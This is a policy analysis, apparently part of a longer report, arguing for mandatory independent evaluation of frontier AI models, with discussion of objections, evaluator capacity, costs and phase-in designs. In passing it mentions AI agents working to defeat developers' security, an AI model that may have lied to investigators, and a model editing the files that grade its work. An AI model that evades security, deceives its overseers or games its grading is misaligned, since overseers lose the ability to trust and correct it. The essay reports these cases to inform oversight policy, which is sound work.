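Another objection is that a legal duty encourages companies to do the minimum. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that this can make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes inside a company. The center's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites New York City's 2021 law on AI hiring tools as a warning. The law requires audits, but its scope appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

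The guidance lists eight conditions for effective assessment and urges auditors to examine incentives inside the company as well as the technology. An auditor who did this at Pellow might find that managers earned a bonus for launching on time, which would help explain why nobody tested for cyberattacks. Checking only that Pellow had run the required tests would not reveal the bonus.

California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan replies that strong legal requirements prevent testing for show. She and O'Shaughnessy could both be right, because a law can require more days of testing but can't make Pellow's engineers take the findings seriously.

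Some critics fear that audits would falsely reassure people. Keller Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, argues that licensed verifiers in a market would compete on speed and cost. People who buy a building usually want strict fire rules because they could die in a fire, but a business buying AI might prefer a lightly checked model with more features, since most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. He adds that penalties for bad auditors can be trivial. For example, the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of $745,000.

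Waiting would not solve this problem, because companies that choose and pay their own auditors will have the same incentives in 2030. Scholl's argument is a good reason to change who chooses the auditors, although he notes that assigning them at random would remove the competition that is supposed to improve their methods. California's experts share some of his concern. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) reports that their plan is meant to ensure that audits are accurate and not just "regulatory theater".

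Finally, evaluation could slow American companies down while foreign competitors keep going. CNBC reports that President Trump has signalled he doesn't want to impede an industry that is driving the economy. If a developer released four models a year and waited four weeks for each evaluation, it would spend 16 weeks waiting. Testing during development would remove much of that delay. A law could also apply to foreign companies that sell models in the United States, but it couldn't slow their work at home.

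### The case for acting now

Evaluators currently get whatever time developers choose to give them. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five to evaluate GPT-6 Astra, so SecureBio reduced the scope of its work, but it got only four. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. He expects this to get worse.

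Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, says companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be. The companies' bargaining power is probably the best argument for acting soon, because better testing methods would not have given SecureBio any more time.

The incidents of 2026 also show that companies' own testing has not been enough. In September, California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cited inaction by Congress, apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products, and AI agents that had worked to defeat their developers' security. The order also told state agencies to speed up work on the state's two new laws on verifiers and auditors, according to the Governor of California.

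But some of these incidents happened during safety tests, so they are better evidence for involving evaluators earlier and supervising tests than for adding another test just before release.

Relying on disclosure alone also has problems. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that without required outside verification, the state may enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. The lack of verification also limits how far SB 53 can solve Carnegie's dilemma, since much of the evidence comes from the companies that future laws would regulate. Independent test results would be better evidence, and legislators could start collecting them before knowing what counts as a good score.

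A mandate might also create the profession needed to carry it out. Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, argue that guaranteed demand would encourage new evaluators to enter the field and bring prices down. This would help small developers most, since they can't afford to hire experts in every field. Businesses that build products on AI models would benefit too, because a start-up can rarely demand safety certificates from a giant AI company the way a carmaker can from its suppliers.

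The EU already requires very large online platforms to undergo outside audits every year, even though the industry that assesses them was also young when the requirement began. This is a useful precedent for starting early, but it doesn't show that the resulting audits are good.

Rob Wiblin argues in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that AI systems might be able to do essentially all the work of building their successors by the summer of 2027, so he wants rules in place within three to six months, or nine at most. This is a forecast about very uncertain technology, and legislators shouldn't treat it as a deadline. But if he is right, even California's present timetable is too slow, because SB 813 gives the state until January 2028 to write criteria for verifiers.

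### Who could pass a mandate?

California could probably act first. In a Carnegie survey in spring 2026, roughly three in four Californians said the government should require testing of advanced models, Jefferson Public Radio reports. According to Wiblin, Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses of the state legislature, and AI companies couldn't realistically move all their researchers out of California within months.

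Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects that Congress would find it difficult to override a presidential veto of AI safety rules without weakening them until they are not very useful. An override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Wiblin expects Democrats to have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they would need up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Public opinion might help, since he reports that four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development.

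This makes OpenAI's position less helpful than it sounds. In September 2026 Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, told reporters that he had met one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors to support the act's provision on independent verifiers. According to CNBC, he also wrote that OpenAI would prefer the federal government to require independent assessments, but that California could "help establish the rules of the road" until it did.

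OpenAI also endorsed California's two bills, but those are voluntary. The federal bill would let OpenAI choose its own verifier, and the July text would stop states from adding new auditing duties. Even so, other developers have a harder time calling mandatory evaluation unworkable when one of the largest has asked for it.

### Are there enough evaluators?

Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Only a few of them can do the hardest frontier tests. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Kevin Werbach of the University of Pennsylvania told CNBC that the evaluation ecosystem is "not robust enough right now".

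The field is growing quickly, though. METR said in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, but the new commitments may cover several years, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Vals AI, a company that tests how models perform in particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026. Both grew while no American law in force required outside audits, which suggests that a mandate is not the only way to attract money.

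A rough estimate shows how many people a mandate might need. Suppose it covers six developers, the number that signed the White House accord, and each releases four new or substantially modified models a year. That makes 24 models. **The estimates below also assume 220 working days a year, and the real numbers could be very different.**

| Work required | Assumed effort | Full-time evaluators needed |
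|---|---|---|
| Test each model for cyberattack, biology and alignment risks | 4 people for 20 working days in each of the three fields | About 26 |
| Study each developer in depth once a year | 6 people for 4 months, as in Apollo's work at OpenAI | 12 |
| Do the same in-depth study for every model | 6 people for 4 months | 48 |

The first two kinds of work would together need about 38 people, which seems achievable. Repeating the in-depth study for every model would take four times as many people as doing it once for each developer, so the law should require one in-depth study of the company as a whole and shorter tests for each model.

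But an annual average doesn't show how many evaluators the busiest periods require. If all six developers launched a model in the same month, the short tests alone would occupy 72 people. The total also depends on evaluators being interchangeable, but a biologist can't take over a hacking test.

Evaluators could do more with help from AI, but they may not be able to trust it. Investigators of the Hugging Face break-in relied on a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same family as the agents they were investigating. They couldn't rule out that it had lied to them, The Next Web reports. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge said the field was using flawed tools to make up for "completely inadequate human time".

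### What would it cost?

That inquiry used about $400,000 in computing credits in six days. A complete evaluation of a new model might cost more or less, depending mainly on staff time and how long each test runs. If it costs $2 million, which is only a guess, evaluating four models a year would cost a developer $8 million.

The smallest company that could count as a large developer under the FRONTIER Act spends $1 billion on AI development over three years, or about $333 million a year. Evaluation would add 2.4% to that. For a company that spends $10 billion over three years, it would add only 0.24%. Both could afford it, but the smaller company would pay ten times as much relative to its spending. Charging developers in proportion to their spending would remove this difference.

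CalMatters reports that California's experts recommend a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay to auditors, to fund CalCompute, a public computing project. This could make the problem worse, because a thorough audit would attract a larger surcharge than a quick one. A general levy on large developers could raise the same money without discouraging thorough audits.

### How could a law phase it in?

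McKernon and colleagues wanted to make evaluations a condition of registration once better methods existed. But without a date or a clear test of readiness, such a plan could be postponed forever. A law could instead start with the duties that are already justified and add others later.

| Design | Objections it meets | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Record results first and set pass marks later | Immature methods; false reassurance | Officials may never get round to the pass marks |
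| Start with the largest developers | Too few evaluators; cost to smaller firms | A smaller company may build a dangerous model |
| Require tests only where methods are established | Immature methods; too few evaluators | Most alignment problems go untested |
| Excuse developers that can't find an evaluator | Too few evaluators | A developer may not look very hard |
| Set review dates | Rules that no longer work | Companies get regular chances to weaken the law |

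Recording results first is the best answer to Carnegie's dilemma. On the estimate above, officials would have results for 48 models after two years. They could see how many hours of attack a typical safeguard withstands and which tests give similar results when repeated. But they should be careful about turning the average into a pass mark. If most safeguards fail within 60 hours, a pass mark of 60 hours would treat poor protection as normal.

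Requiring only established tests carries the same risk as New York City's hiring law. Pellow would have to show that its model blocks known jailbreaks, but nobody would have to check whether the model edits the files that grade its work. A better rule would require alignment tests from the start and record the results without setting a pass mark.

California's plan is narrow in a different way, because it covers only catastrophic risk. Its coauthors told CalMatters that evaluating models for other harms will be easier once the state has credentialed auditors for catastrophic risk. That is plausible, but the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that affect people most. Legislators could set a date to consider extending the law to issues such as discrimination and children's safety.

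The exemption for developers that can't find an evaluator comes from Soder and Oueslati, who would grant it after a four-week search. The final EU code has a similar exemption. If a successful search took the full four weeks and the evaluation took 20 working days, Pellow would have to start searching about eight weeks before launch. To check that the search was genuine, the registry office could itself send Pellow's request to every accredited evaluator.

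None of these designs does much to stop companies from doing the minimum. Starting with the largest developers would also delay them before some of their smaller competitors, although the law could reduce those delays by letting testing begin during development. Setting minimum working times and levels of access for evaluators would help more, since a developer that did only what the law required would still have to give its evaluator enough time.

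The law should specify what happens if officials miss a review date. If the whole mandate expired, companies that opposed it could end it just by delaying the review. The law could instead let each required test expire after 18 months unless officials renewed it, while keeping the duty to have an outside evaluation in force. Evaluators would then have to choose a replacement for any expired test and explain why it was suitable.
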